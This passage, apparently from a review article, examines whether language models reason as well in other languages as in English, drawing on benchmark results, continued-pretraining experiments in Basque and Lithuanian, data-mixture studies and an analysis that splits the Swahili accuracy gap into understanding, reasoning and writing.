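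*MultiZebraLogic* (Bruun and Smart, 2025) found no clear gap between English and Danish on another kind of puzzle, the zebra puzzle. Such a puzzle might give clues about who lives in each house in a row, what their jobs are and which books they like. Bruun and Smart generated puzzles in nine Germanic languages but compared models only in English and Danish. They also added irrelevant clues, such as that one resident knows that snails are molluscs. On large puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 40 percent in English and 33 percent in Danish. When the Danish puzzles were about smørrebrød (open sandwiches) instead of houses, it solved 42 percent.

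None of these differences is statistically significant, but the comparison used only 100 puzzles of each kind. The 7-point difference between English and Danish houses has a standard error of about 7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no gap to a gap of 20 points. Danish is closely related to English and has a good deal of text, and o3-mini could reason in any language. The result is encouraging for Danish speakers but does not conflict with the Hindi result.

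### Remembering a fact and reasoning from it

*Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* reports experiments that separate recall from reasoning. The first used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. To answer, a model has to recall roughly when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, and then compare the dates. The researchers fine-tuned models in English and tested them in nine other languages, with and without the relevant facts in the prompt. They measured how much of the English performance carried over:

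transfer ratio = (share − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

The share is the proportion of questions the model answers correctly in English that it also answers correctly in the other language. Suppose a test has four options per question, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time. If a model gets 80 questions right in English and 74 of those 80 right in German, the share is 92.5 percent and the transfer ratio is (0.925 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 90 percent.

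Supplying the facts raised the transfer ratio for every model and language. For LLaMA-2, which the researchers examined more closely, the ratio rose steadily as they supplied more of the facts. When a model had to recall the facts itself, it often succeeded in English but failed in another language.

The second experiment removed recall as far as possible. The questions involved adding numbers, rearranging lists of words and making deductions about invented things. In one example, Alex is Aurora Vale and everything that is Aurora Vale is Omicron Delta, so Alex is Omicron Delta. After fine-tuning in English, transfer ratios often exceeded 90 percent in seven of the nine languages. Fine-tuning in German, Chinese, Arabic or Hebrew instead made no significant difference.

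LLaMA-2 was an exception, transferring poorly to Arabic and Hebrew, languages in which it was weak. The researchers then tested versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral that other developers had trained further on one of those languages, through continued pretraining, fine-tuning or both. Transfer improved greatly, passing 95 percent for Hebrew. Better Hebrew apparently let the models use a skill they had learned in English, as expected under the common-core view. Some of those versions had also been fine-tuned on Hebrew, so the gain is not all due to pretraining.

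Deduction transfers almost perfectly in these experiments, even though models did badly at reasoning in Hindi script on the island puzzles. An important difference is that the model in the transfer experiments could output only the letter of an option or a yes or no, so it never had to write out an argument in the other language. The models were also small and old by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters each. The experiments are good evidence that short deductions transfer once a model can read the question, but they don't show that a model can sustain thousands of tokens of reasoning in Hebrew.

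### Why science scores are harder to interpret

Science questions usually require both recall and reasoning. To find the pressure of a gas, a student has to remember the gas law and then calculate. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on the same 11,829 multiple-choice questions in 29 languages. The questions cover science, law and other academic subjects and come from *MMLU-Pro* (2024), an English test with ten options per question that requires more deliberate reasoning than the older, more factual MMLU.

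Xuan and colleagues found gaps of up to 24.3 points between high- and low-resource languages. GPT-4.1 scored 79.8 percent in English and averaged 72.7 percent across all the languages tested. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 75 percent and scored slightly higher in French than in English.

If recall transfers as badly in these models as it did in the smaller ones, the gaps in MMLU-ProX scores overstate the difference in reasoning. More Yoruba text in pretraining could then raise a model's science score just by adding facts. The scores alone cannot separate missing facts from weaker reasoning, but experimenters could print the necessary facts beside each question, as in the StrategyQA experiment, and see how much of the gap remained.

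Some of the scores are probably poor measures of either reasoning or the ability to write in a language. Some models got as few as 0.6 percent of the questions right in some African languages, when random guessing among ten options would give about 10 percent. Presumably they often failed to produce an answer that the marking program could recognise. GPT-4o scored 59.9 percent in English and 69.6 percent in German, while *MMLU-Pro* reports 72.6 percent for GPT-4o on the original English test. A different model version or prompt could explain the lower English score, which is unlikely to reflect a real weakness in English.

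Translation quality also varied, though not by much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated the questions and revised its translations, and other models checked them. Professional translators then rated a sample in 15 languages, giving the Korean translations 4.90 out of 5 for accuracy and the Yoruba ones 4.06. The questions thus tend to be slightly worse in languages where models are also weaker.

### Questions written by native speakers

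A translated test can't include puns, local customs or units of measurement that the original lacked. For *MultiNRC*, Fabbri, Mares and colleagues asked native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese to write new questions, and kept 1,055. Some depend on grammar or wordplay, and others combine a calculation with local knowledge.

One Spanish question is about a fridge in Tijuana that costs "20 milagritos" including VAT. The buyer pays twelve monthly instalments, each equal to the VAT in that price, then gets back the VAT on the total paid. The solver has to know that milagritos are thousands of pesos and that VAT near the US border is 8 percent instead of the usual 16. The rest is school arithmetic. The VAT in 20,000 pesos is 1,481.48, twelve payments come to 17,777.78, and taking off 8 percent leaves 16,355.56.

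The best of the 14 models tested, OpenAI's o3-pro, answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. This score is a poor measure of general ability, because Fabbri and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five leading models had failed. The comparison with English is more informative. Annotators translated the mathematical and cultural questions into English, and the models answered both versions.

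| Original language | Change in mathematics when asked in English (points) | Change in cultural questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +19.1 | +3.5 |
| Chinese | +12.5 | +1.4 |
| French | +1.0 | −5.0 |

Fabbri and colleagues think the models recall background facts more easily in English. In one case, o3 got the value of a coin wrong in French but right in English. This agrees with the finding that recall transfers badly between languages, and here the effect appears in much stronger models and in languages with plenty of text. For the cultural questions, they suspect the models often lack the knowledge in any language, so translation can't help.

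The selection of questions probably inflates the gains. Several models had already failed each question in its original language, but the English versions were not filtered in the same way, so some improvement would appear even if language made no difference. Selection can't explain all of the improvement, because the French questions went through the same filter and scores on them barely rose. A translator may also have made some questions easier by replacing slang with plain English. The Spanish figure is therefore a risky measure of how much worse models reason in Spanish.

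### The strongest models

For the best commercial models, the answer depends on the language and the task. On corrected MGSM, the gap had nearly vanished by late 2025, even in Swahili and Telugu. On the less common languages of PluraMath, Hämmerl and colleagues found GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 much more stable than smaller models, but the tight token limit makes it hard to tell how large their remaining gaps are. Neither study includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. These newer models are unlikely to struggle with school arithmetic in French or Swahili. It is less clear whether they can do olympiad mathematics as well in Amharic or Chuvash as in English, and even less clear whether they can write out the whole argument in Amharic.

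## Does training on more languages raise reasoning or only fluency?

Test scores show which languages a finished model does worse in, but not what its pretraining contributed. Measuring that contribution requires varying the pretraining and testing fluency and problem-solving separately. Some researchers have taught an existing model a new language. Others have fine-tuned different base models on the same reasoning traces, or pretrained small models from scratch on different mixtures of languages.

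### Fluent Basque and wrong answers

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, asked whether a model that learns to predict text in a new language also learns to answer questions in it. They started mainly from Llama 2, a family of Meta models whose original training text was less than 0.005 percent Basque. They continued pretraining one copy on Basque alone and another on Basque mixed with English, with English making up 20 percent of the text. Both copies trained for 10,000 steps, so the mixed-language copy got about a fifth less Basque.

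They measured fluency by perplexity on Basque text held back from training. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 3 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely tokens. For ability they used multiple-choice questions written in Basque, covering trivia, exams, language proficiency and reading, on which guessing scores 25.6 percent. The last column of the table gives scores on Copain, a pattern-finding test explained below.

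| Model | Continued pretraining | Perplexity | Basque questions (%) | Copain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | none | 23.64 | 27.4 | 44.7 |
| | Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| | Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9 | 20.1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | none | 13.66 | 29.5 | 49.2 |
| | Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5 | 47.8 |
| | Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | none | 2.18 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
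| | Basque and English | 1.73 | 55.8 | 42.0 |
| | Basque only | 1.82 | 54.8 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | none | 2.28 | 42.2 | 51.9 |
| | Basque and English | 1.52 | 49.4 | 50.2 |
| | Basque only | 1.48 | 46.0 | 43.6 |

The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gives the clearest result. The copy trained only on Basque was very slightly better at predicting Basque but 7 points worse at answering questions in it. Similarly, training the smaller Llama 2 on Arabic alone halved its perplexity, from 4.36 to 2.12, but raised its accuracy on Arabic exam questions only from 32.5 to 32.7 percent. In Indonesian, perplexity also halved, while accuracy rose only from 26.7 to 26.9 percent.

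The effect was much weaker for Llama 3.1, where adding English improved results by only a point. Elhady and colleagues think this is because Llama 3.1 already predicted Basque fairly well, so training on Basque alone disrupted it less.

Perplexity is a poor guide, perhaps because even small models seem to acquire linguistic skill. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites studies in which models with 100 million parameters matched 70-billion-parameter models in this skill. If so, a model can learn good grammar and idiom long before it can do much else in a language.

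### What the model forgot

A model could fail a Basque multiple-choice test because it knows too little Basque, or because it can no longer follow the pattern of the solved examples in the prompt. Elhady and colleagues built Copain, short for "contextual pattern inference", to distinguish between these causes. A typical prompt gives the lines "85, 24, 63: 85", "29, 47, 79: 79" and "59, 77, 41: 77", followed by "19, 81, 88:". The model has to infer from the examples that the answer is the largest number. Other tasks ask for the smallest or median number, the only even or odd one, or the first or last letter in alphabetical order. The seven tasks have 150 items each and contain no words.

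Picking an item at random from each list would score about 31 percent. After training on Basque alone, the smaller Llama 2 scored 20 percent, so it had lost an ability unrelated to Basque and often did not even copy an item from the list.

Within the first few steps of Basque-only training, the score fell almost to zero, and it then recovered slowly and only in part. With English in the mixture, the score slipped a little over the first 2,000 steps and then held steady. The difference did not appear on the Basque questions until much later, between steps 2,000 and 4,000, when the copy trained with English suddenly gained 8 points. The Basque-only copy never made a similar gain.

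Elhady and colleagues traced the damage to how far the parameters moved from their starting values. The copy trained only on Basque had moved 7 times as far as the copy trained with English included by step 100, and 15 times as far by step 1,000. It moved farther in its first 10 steps than the other copy did in the whole run.

The larger Llama 2 scored 42.4 percent on the Basque questions when English text stopped after 1,000 of the 10,000 training steps, and 42.5 percent when it continued to the end. If English had helped by supplying knowledge or reasoning skill that carried over into Basque, removing it that early should have hurt. English seems to have helped mostly by slowing the change of language enough for the model to keep what it had already learned.

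A second remedy used no English at all. At regular intervals, the training program replaced the parameters with a weighted average of their current and earlier values:

new value = 0.92 × earlier value + 0.08 × current value

With this averaging, the two Llama 2 models reached 34.9 and 41.4 percent on the Basque questions, close to the scores with English. For Basque, the program averaged after every step, which under the published formula amounts to making each step about 12 times smaller. But when Elhady and colleagues made the steps 10 times smaller without averaging, perplexity stayed at 8.29 and accuracy didn't improve. The actual procedure presumably differed from the published formula, so the experiment with early English is the safer evidence.

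Preserving old abilities was not enough. With LoRA, which restricts training to a small set of added parameters, the smaller Llama 2 kept a Copain score of 39.6 percent but got only 28.0 percent on the Basque questions. A low Copain score also did not always mean worse exam results. After training on Arabic and English, the model scored 32.6 percent on Copain, hardly better than random guessing, but did slightly better on Arabic exams than before.

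Most of these tests require recall and reading more than reasoning. The exception is a Basque translation of the MGSM word problems, which the smaller Llama 2 had to solve by writing out its steps.

| Continued pretraining | Basque word problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 2.4 |
| Basque and English | 9.6 |
| Basque only | 1.9 |
| Basque only, with averaging | 5.6 |

Training on Basque quadrupled the score, but only in the copy of the model that could still use the examples. We would expect this if the model could already do some arithmetic but needed Basque to apply it. However, the scores of 9.6 and 5.6 percent represent only 24 and 14 correct answers out of 250, and a difference of ten could be partly luck. It is also hard to detect the effects of language on reasoning in a model that fails nine problems in ten.

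Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, found something similar in Lithuanian. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on ordinary Lithuanian web pages, and its average accuracy fell on a group of tests in English and Lithuanian. The group included GSM8K, the English word problems from which MGSM comes. They then added a penalty for changing parameters that mattered to the model's existing knowledge:

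loss = loss on Lithuanian text + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ* is its value before the Lithuanian training, and Fᵢ estimates how much the model's answers to academic questions depend on it. With λ above a million, the model kept its mathematical ability. Moderate penalties also improved scores on five of the seven Lithuanian tests, including the word problems.

The evidence on fluency is less clear than in the Basque experiments. When the model was trained without the penalty, its answers were easy for another Lithuanian model to predict, which suggests that it wrote fluently. But on a different set of questions and answers, the settings with lower perplexity also tended to have higher accuracy. Šliogeris and colleagues work at a small company and ran each setting for about four hours, so their report is supporting evidence at most. Its results do match the Basque finding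 that training on web text in a new language teaches a model the language and can wipe out its mathematical ability.

### Four base models, one set of English traces

The comparison by Barua and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of pretraining on a hundred languages than the effect of adding one language to an English-centred model. They fine-tuned four base models on the same 20,000 English reasoning traces about mathematics, code and science. Because all the traces were in English, any ability to reason in Thai or Swahili had to come from pretraining or carry over from English.

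Barua and colleagues tested four models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in English and nine other languages. Two were Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is the same model after training on more than a trillion further tokens of mathematics in English and Chinese. The other two, Qwen3-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, were pretrained more broadly. For native reasoning, the researchers began each trace with a phrase in the intended language and counted an answer only if at least 90 percent of the text was in that language.

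For Qwen2.5-7B with native reasoning, English performance recovered is 32.3 ÷ 90.2, or 36 percent.

| Base model | English accuracy (%) | English-pivoted average (%) | Recovered (%) | Native average (%) | Recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.2 | 80.4 | 89 | 32.3 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 92.2 | 81.4 | 88 | 12.6 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.6 | 90.4 | 96 | 62.0 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.6 | 74.4 | 97 | 39.7 | 52 |

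When the two broadly pretrained models reasoned in English, they lost almost no accuracy on questions in other languages. When they reasoned in the question's language, they kept a much larger share of their English accuracy than Qwen2.5-7B did, but still lost between a third and a half of it.

The same pattern holds on 60 harder problems from the AIME competition, though all the numbers are lower. Qwen3 recovered 95 percent of its English accuracy with English-pivoted reasoning and 38 percent with native reasoning, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered 79 and 20 percent. These results roughly match the prediction from the foundation view.

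### How the ratio can flatter a weak model

Gemma 3 has the highest English-pivoted recovery in the table but the lowest English-pivoted accuracy. Recovery is a ratio, so it doesn't show which model solves more problems in a given language. A Thai speaker would get more correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 87.0 percent of the Thai problems with English pivoting, against 73.8 percent for Gemma. A Swahili speaker would get more from Gemma, which solved 67.0 percent of the Swahili problems, against 50.4 percent for Qwen.

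Recovery, the share of its English score that a model keeps in another language, can be higher for one model simply because that model is weaker in English. If half the problems on a test are easy and half are hard, a model that solves all of them in English but only the easy half in Telugu recovers 50 percent. A weaker model that solves only the easy half in either language recovers 100 percent, though the two are equally good in Telugu. Something similar happened on the AIME problems with native reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 6.0 percent in the nine languages and Gemma averaged 5.1, yet Gemma's recovery was 36 percent and Qwen2.5's was 20.

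This is less of a problem when comparing Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B, because both models solve over 90 percent of MATH-500 in English. Qwen3's native average is 30 points higher, while its English score is only 4 points higher. English scores above 90 leave little room to improve, so MATH-500 probably understates how much better Qwen3 is in general. AIME leaves more room, and there Qwen3's English accuracy was two fifths higher (42.3 against 30.0 percent), while its native average was more than twice as high (15.9 against 6.0). General improvement therefore doesn't fully explain the gains in the other languages.

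### Which languages gained

If adding languages caused the improvement, the gains should be largest in the added languages. Barua and colleagues list four of their nine test languages as covered by Qwen2.5 and all nine as covered by Qwen3. Grouping their MATH-500 scores by whether Qwen2.5 already covered the language gives these average gains from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B.

| Test languages | Gain, English-pivoted (points) | Gain, native (points) |
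|---|---|---|
| Already covered: Chinese, French, Japanese, Thai | 5.5 | 27.4 |
| Newly covered: Afrikaans, Latvian, Marathi, Telugu, Swahili | 13.6 | 31.7 |

As expected, comprehension improved more than twice as much in the newly covered languages as in those Qwen2.5 already covered, though the latter were already close to the English score and had less to gain. Native reasoning, however, improved almost as much in the languages already covered. In Thai, for example, it rose from 28.6 to 77.4 percent, and in Japanese from 33.4 to 77.6. On AIME, the languages already covered gained 12.9 points, compared with 7.5 for the newly covered ones.

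This could be evidence that text in some languages improves reasoning in others, but Qwen3 also had more text overall than Qwen2.5, and may have had much more in Japanese and Thai. The added languages can't have produced the result simply by enabling the model to read new languages.

Some of the native gains come from the scoring rule, which counts a trace as wrong if it isn't in the required language. On AIME, Qwen2.5-7B stayed in French in only 45 percent of its traces. It got about 35 percent of those right, slightly more than Qwen3 (32 percent), so the rise in the French score from 15.7 for Qwen2.5-7B to 31.0 for Qwen3 could be entirely due to staying in French. Staying in the required language can't fully explain the gains in Japanese or Thai, where Qwen2.5-7B used the right language over 90 percent of the time and still got almost everything wrong.

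Gemma 3 is a useful check on data volume because it trained on a third fewer tokens than Qwen2.5 and is much weaker in English. In the four languages Qwen2.5 covered, Gemma's native average on MATH-500 was 41 percent, against 51 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. In the five languages Qwen2.5 lacked, Gemma averaged 39 percent, against 17 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. In Swahili, Gemma solved 40.4 percent of the problems, Qwen3 solved 21.2 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 0.2 percent.

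A general advantage can't easily explain why Gemma wins in one group and loses in the other. This split is probably the best evidence in the comparison that having a language in pretraining helps a model reason in that language. But the models also differ in other ways. Gemma is larger and learned partly by distillation, and Barua and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA, while they changed all the parameters of the Qwen models. LoRA reduced forgetting in the Basque experiments, so Gemma may have kept more of its Swahili through the English fine-tuning than the other models did.

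### More mathematics, worse Chinese

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the same broad pretraining as Qwen2.5-7B, plus much more mathematics. It scored slightly higher than Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 when both reasoned in English, whether the questions were in English or another language. When both reasoned in the language of the question, it averaged 12.6 percent, compared with 32.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 46 points lower than Qwen2.5-7B in French and 39 points lower in Afrikaans.

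Its score in Chinese also fell, from 76.2 to 39.8, even though the extra mathematics was partly in Chinese. If native reasoning only required mathematical skill and knowledge of the language, this model should have improved more in Chinese than in any other language except English.

Part of the drop again comes from switching languages. On AIME, Qwen2.5-7B always reasoned in Chinese when told to, while the mathematics model did so 72 percent of the time. But even among the traces that stayed in Chinese, only about 13 percent were right, compared with 21 percent before. Barua and colleagues also found that when the model began reasoning in French and then switched to English, it was right 15.6 percent of the time, compared with 38.0 percent on the same French questions when it reasoned in English from the start. Starting in French seems to have hurt its reasoning in a way that switching to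 English didn't fix.

This result is consistent with the common-core view if the extra training strengthened the core but damaged the layers that turn its output into French or Chinese. It counts more against the idea that better reasoning automatically becomes available in every language a model writes. As in the Basque and Lithuanian experiments, long training on a narrow kind of text made the model worse at something the text didn't exercise, although nobody has checked whether this model's parameters moved unusually far.

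### From 25 languages to 400

All these comparisons start with models that companies had already pretrained. For *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters, so they could control the mixture of languages. In the experiment closest to this section's question, every 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 40 billion were English. The other 60 billion came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 languages with the most text on the web, depending on the model.

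They divided the 60 billion tokens in two ways. In the natural mixture, each language's share followed the amount of text available. In the flattened mixture, it followed

share of language l = wₗ^(1/3.3) ÷ Σ w^(1/3.3)

where w is the amount of text in a language, measured in words. If one language has a thousand times as much text as another, it gets a thousand times as many tokens in the natural mixture but only about eight times as many in the flattened one.

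| Languages besides English | English test average, natural mixture (%) | English test average, flattened mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.1 | 43.2 |
| 50 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| 100 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| 200 | 49.1 | 42.4 |
| 400 | 49.6 | 42.1 |

Each average has a margin of about 1.9 points, so English scores barely changed in either column. Foroutan and colleagues found little sign of the "curse of multilinguality" that earlier work had warned of, in which each new language takes capacity away from the others. They attribute the curse to limited model capacity and to training on too much poor-quality text from rare languages.

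The natural column is a weak test of breadth because the top 25 languages still received 55 of the 60 billion tokens in the 400-language run. The other 375 averaged about 14 million tokens each, so the model saw almost the same text as in the 25-language run. The flattened mixture is a better test because it gave those 375 languages 38 billion tokens. With that mixture, English test scores fell by about a point, and English loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rose only from 2.675 to 2.707.

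This counts slightly against the transfer view. If training on more languages helps a network learn better abstractions, we might expect its English performance to improve, and it didn't. But even the model trained on the fewest languages had 25 besides English, which may already be enough for any sharing between languages that will occur.

The gap between the two columns is more favourable to the transfer view. With 25 languages, both models saw the same amount of English and had almost the same English loss, but the model trained on the natural mixture scored 7 points higher on English tests. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the advantage to languages such as German and French, which resemble English and take a larger share of the natural mixture. If that's right, text in these languages made the model better at English tasks without making it better at predicting English. But a gap this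 large is odd for models with almost the same loss. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, the scores were 75.1 and 63.6 percent. Somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

They also pretrained models with no English and report that English loss fell as the share of widely used languages rose. A caption in the paper describes the opposite trend, apparently by mistake. Related languages may explain this drop too, but so may the English phrases on German and French web pages.

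Foroutan and colleagues found little transfer from English to other languages. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on a fixed 90 billion tokens in 29 other languages and added increasing amounts of English, up to 60 percent of the total. Test scores in the other languages hardly changed. Models trained first on English alone also ended with about the same loss in other languages as models trained on all the languages from the start. Early English mattered more in the Basque experiments, but the model there already had abilities it could lose.

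None of these tests measures reasoning over many steps. They cover reading comprehension, common sense, story endings and exam questions, mostly in multiple-choice form. On a multilingual version of MMLU, where guessing scores 25 percent, the models trained on the natural mixture scored about 31 percent. They were trained on 100 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the number used for Gemma 3. Models this weak would probably fail almost every competition problem in any language, so the mixture of languages could not visibly change their scores.

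*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing every document containing two languages lowered translation quality by 56 percent on BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. Results on understanding and reasoning tests hardly changed. Seeing languages side by side therefore matters much more for translation than for answering short questions. As in other controlled pretraining studies, however, the "reasoning" tests were again limited to multiple-choice questions, here on science and everyday situations.

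*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) compares four training schedules for English–French models on much the same tests. At the largest training budget, the models from all four schedules scored between 39.7 and 40.9 percent on English school science questions.

### What else changed between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3

The evidence that more languages improve long reasoning comes mainly from comparing models of different generations. Barua and colleagues used the same fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 and call the comparison controlled. But besides covering more languages, Qwen3 had twice as much pretraining text and an extra stage rich in science, code and reasoning. Jinnai's comparison of two Japanese models has a similar problem.

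Reasoning data can affect results even when the mix of languages stays the same. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments in which 150-million-parameter models trained on a mixture of mathematical web pages and worked solutions. Every run used the same total amount of reasoning data, but the later it was introduced, the worse the models predicted solutions to school word problems. If timing matters that much, Qwen3's extra stage could account for much of its advantage over Qwen2.5. However, the models were extremely small, and the experiments measured how well they predicted solutions, not whether their answers were correct.

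Results from Qwen2.5-Math suggest that reasoning data isn't the whole explanation. Training on more mathematics raised its scores with English-pivoted reasoning but lowered them with native reasoning, whereas Qwen3 improved on both. Something must have kept Qwen3's other languages usable while it learned more mathematics, probably a steady supply of text in those languages. If so, broad coverage would raise native scores partly by preventing forgetting, as a little English did for Llama 2, and not by making the model a better reasoner. This is a guess, since Qwen3's reasoning stage also differed from Qwen2.5-Math's training in its content and data mix.

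Fine-tuning on English traces adds another uncertainty. Barua and colleagues found that a thousand traces in the target language can greatly raise native scores, so a low score after English fine-tuning doesn't show that the base model lacked the ability.

Some experiments change only the language of the data used in later stages of training. In one experiment from *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned only on English examples averaged 55.8 percent. Replacing half of the examples with Russian versions of the other half raised the average to 57.9 percent, even though the model then saw only half as many different problems. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that adding one language to the post-training of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models improved mathematics results by a median of 3.4 percent, or 8.4 percent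 when the added language was also the test language. Mofakhami and colleagues found that even examples without any reasoning can help. When these made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data, accuracy on school problems in languages absent from that data rose from 49 to 67 percent. But all of these models had already been through multilingual pretraining.

No published pretraining experiment appears to vary only the languages and then measure multi-step reasoning. Such an experiment would need three base models: one trained on English, one trained on the same English text plus other languages, and one trained on the same English text plus an equal amount of additional English. The third model would separate the effect of the languages from the effect of more text. All three would then need the same fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and tests in both English and the other languages.

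The obstacle is mostly cost. Models that can solve competition problems have usually been trained on trillions of tokens, and few groups can afford to pretrain three of them to answer a question about one part of the training data. Foroutan and colleagues used 256 GPUs for about 18 hours for each 3-billion-parameter run. At the same speed, training on as many tokens as Gemma 3 would take about three months.

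## Where accuracy is lost: understanding the question, reasoning, or writing the answer

Until someone runs such a pretraining experiment, researchers can test the question less directly on finished models. If a model does badly in Swahili because it misreads the question, more Swahili text in pretraining is an obvious remedy. If it understands the question but cannot keep up a long argument in Swahili, more Swahili newspapers and web pages may not help much. Kang et al. and Barua et al. disagree about which problem reduces accuracy more.

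### Dividing the Swahili gap into stages

Kang and colleagues divide answering into three steps: understanding the question, reasoning in English, and writing the final response. They repair understanding and writing in turn, measure how much accuracy recovers, and attribute the remaining loss to reasoning, which they cannot repair directly.

The total gap is the distance from the model's best language, usually English:

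gap = accuracy in the best language − accuracy in this language

To repair understanding, the researchers put the test's own English version of the question at the start of the reasoning trace and leave the Swahili question in the prompt. To repair writing, they ignore the final response and take the answer from the trace, which catches cases where the model found the right number but wrote it incorrectly in the response.

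The two repairs may overlap, in which case the gain from each depends on which comes first. Kang and colleagues deal with this by Shapley averaging, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint gain. They measure what each repair adds on its own and what it adds when the other is already in place, then take the mean. Write B for accuracy with no repair, U for accuracy with the translation, W for accuracy with the answer taken from the trace, and UW for both:

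understanding = ½ × [(U − B) + (UW − W)]

writing = ½ × [(W − B) + (UW − U)]

reasoning = gap − understanding − writing

If understanding or writing comes out negative, it counts as zero.

For example, Qwen3-4B scored 96.5 percent in English and 29.3 percent in Swahili on the easiest level of PolyMath, which is school arithmetic. Its Swahili score rose to 88.0 percent with the translation, to 31.7 percent with the answer taken from the trace, and to 90.1 percent with both.

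understanding = ½ × [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] = 58.55

writing = ½ × [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] = 2.25

reasoning = 67.2 − 58.55 − 2.25 = 6.4

Understanding therefore accounts for 87 percent of the gap, writing for 3 percent and reasoning for 10 percent.

The misreadings can be very simple. In one Korean question, a candle melts by 2 centimetres an hour and burns from 1 p.m. to 5 p.m. The smallest Qwen3 model in the study read "hour" as "minute" and calculated that the candle would shrink by 480 centimetres instead of 8. Its reasoning trace includes more than one remark that it might have misunderstood the question.

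Applying the same formulas to the published Swahili scores of the other models gives the following.

| Model | Swahili accuracy (%) | With English translation (%) | Gap to best language (points) | Share of gap due to understanding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.2 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3 | 88.0 | 67.2 | 87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3 | 93.3 | 35.0 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3 | 92.0 | 21.9 | 87 |
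| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7 | 88.8 | 17.3 | 55 |

The Swahili gap shrinks by about three quarters between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, mostly because the larger ones understand the questions better. All four models support the same 119 languages, so increasing model size can greatly improve comprehension without adding languages to pretraining. On competition mathematics, which is harder, failure to understand the question still accounts for 86 percent of Qwen3-4B's Swahili gap.

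### What the translation repairs

The method works less well for languages with small gaps. Qwen3-4B scored 8.5 points lower in German than in English, and the translation recovered only about 2 of those points. Under the formula, the rest counts as reasoning loss, but the model had the question in English and reasoned in English, so it's hard to see why its reasoning should have been worse. The German question was still in the prompt, and Peter and colleagues found faulty German questions in MGSM, the source of the test questions. The "reasoning" share is whatever loss the two repairs don't recover, including chance variation. Kang and colleagues' overall averages give more weight to languages with larger gaps, so they mostly reflect results for Swahili and Telugu.

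A faulty question can also inflate the understanding share. If the Swahili version of a problem is wrong, supplying the original English corrects the question, and the method counts the improvement as a failure of comprehension. Faulty questions can't explain most of the Swahili result, because Qwen3-4B also improved when Kang and colleagues gave it GPT-4.1's English translations of the Swahili questions. It scored 85.3 percent with them, almost as high as with the original English, and a translator normally can't recover the original from a faulty question. The Telugu result is less clear. GPT-4.1's translations raised the score from 69.9 to 80.5 percent and the original English raised it to 87.7, so up to 7 of the 18 points could come from faulty questions or GPT-4.1's mistakes.

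Kang and colleagues also compared how well five models translate ten languages into English with how well they solve arithmetic problems in those languages, relative to their best language. The correlation was 0.951. This fits their account, but models would probably do badly on both measures in languages with little training text even if that account were wrong, so the experiments with supplied translations are better evidence.

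### Translating only some of the questions

If misunderstanding is the problem, a developer could translate only the questions that the model misunderstands, which Kang and colleagues call selective translation. They trained a small classifier to predict whether the model had misunderstood a question, based on its internal state at the end of its trace. When the classifier predicts a misunderstanding, GPT-4.1 translates the question and the model starts again.

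Translating only the 19 percent of arithmetic problems that the classifier flagged raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy over ten languages from 81.1 to 88.0 percent. Translating all of them gave 89.4 percent. In Swahili, the classifier flagged 86 percent of the problems, and accuracy rose from 29.3 to 81.3 percent. The classifier worked nearly as well when given only the first 2,048 tokens of the trace, so signs of a misunderstanding appear early. The gains on science questions were smaller, from 72.7 to 74.3 percent, and gpt-oss-20b did not improve on them.

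When Kang and Kim tried the classifier with Qwen3-8B on competition problems, it sent 63.5 percent of the English questions for translation into English. Presumably it had partly learned to recognise hard problems instead of ones the model had misread.

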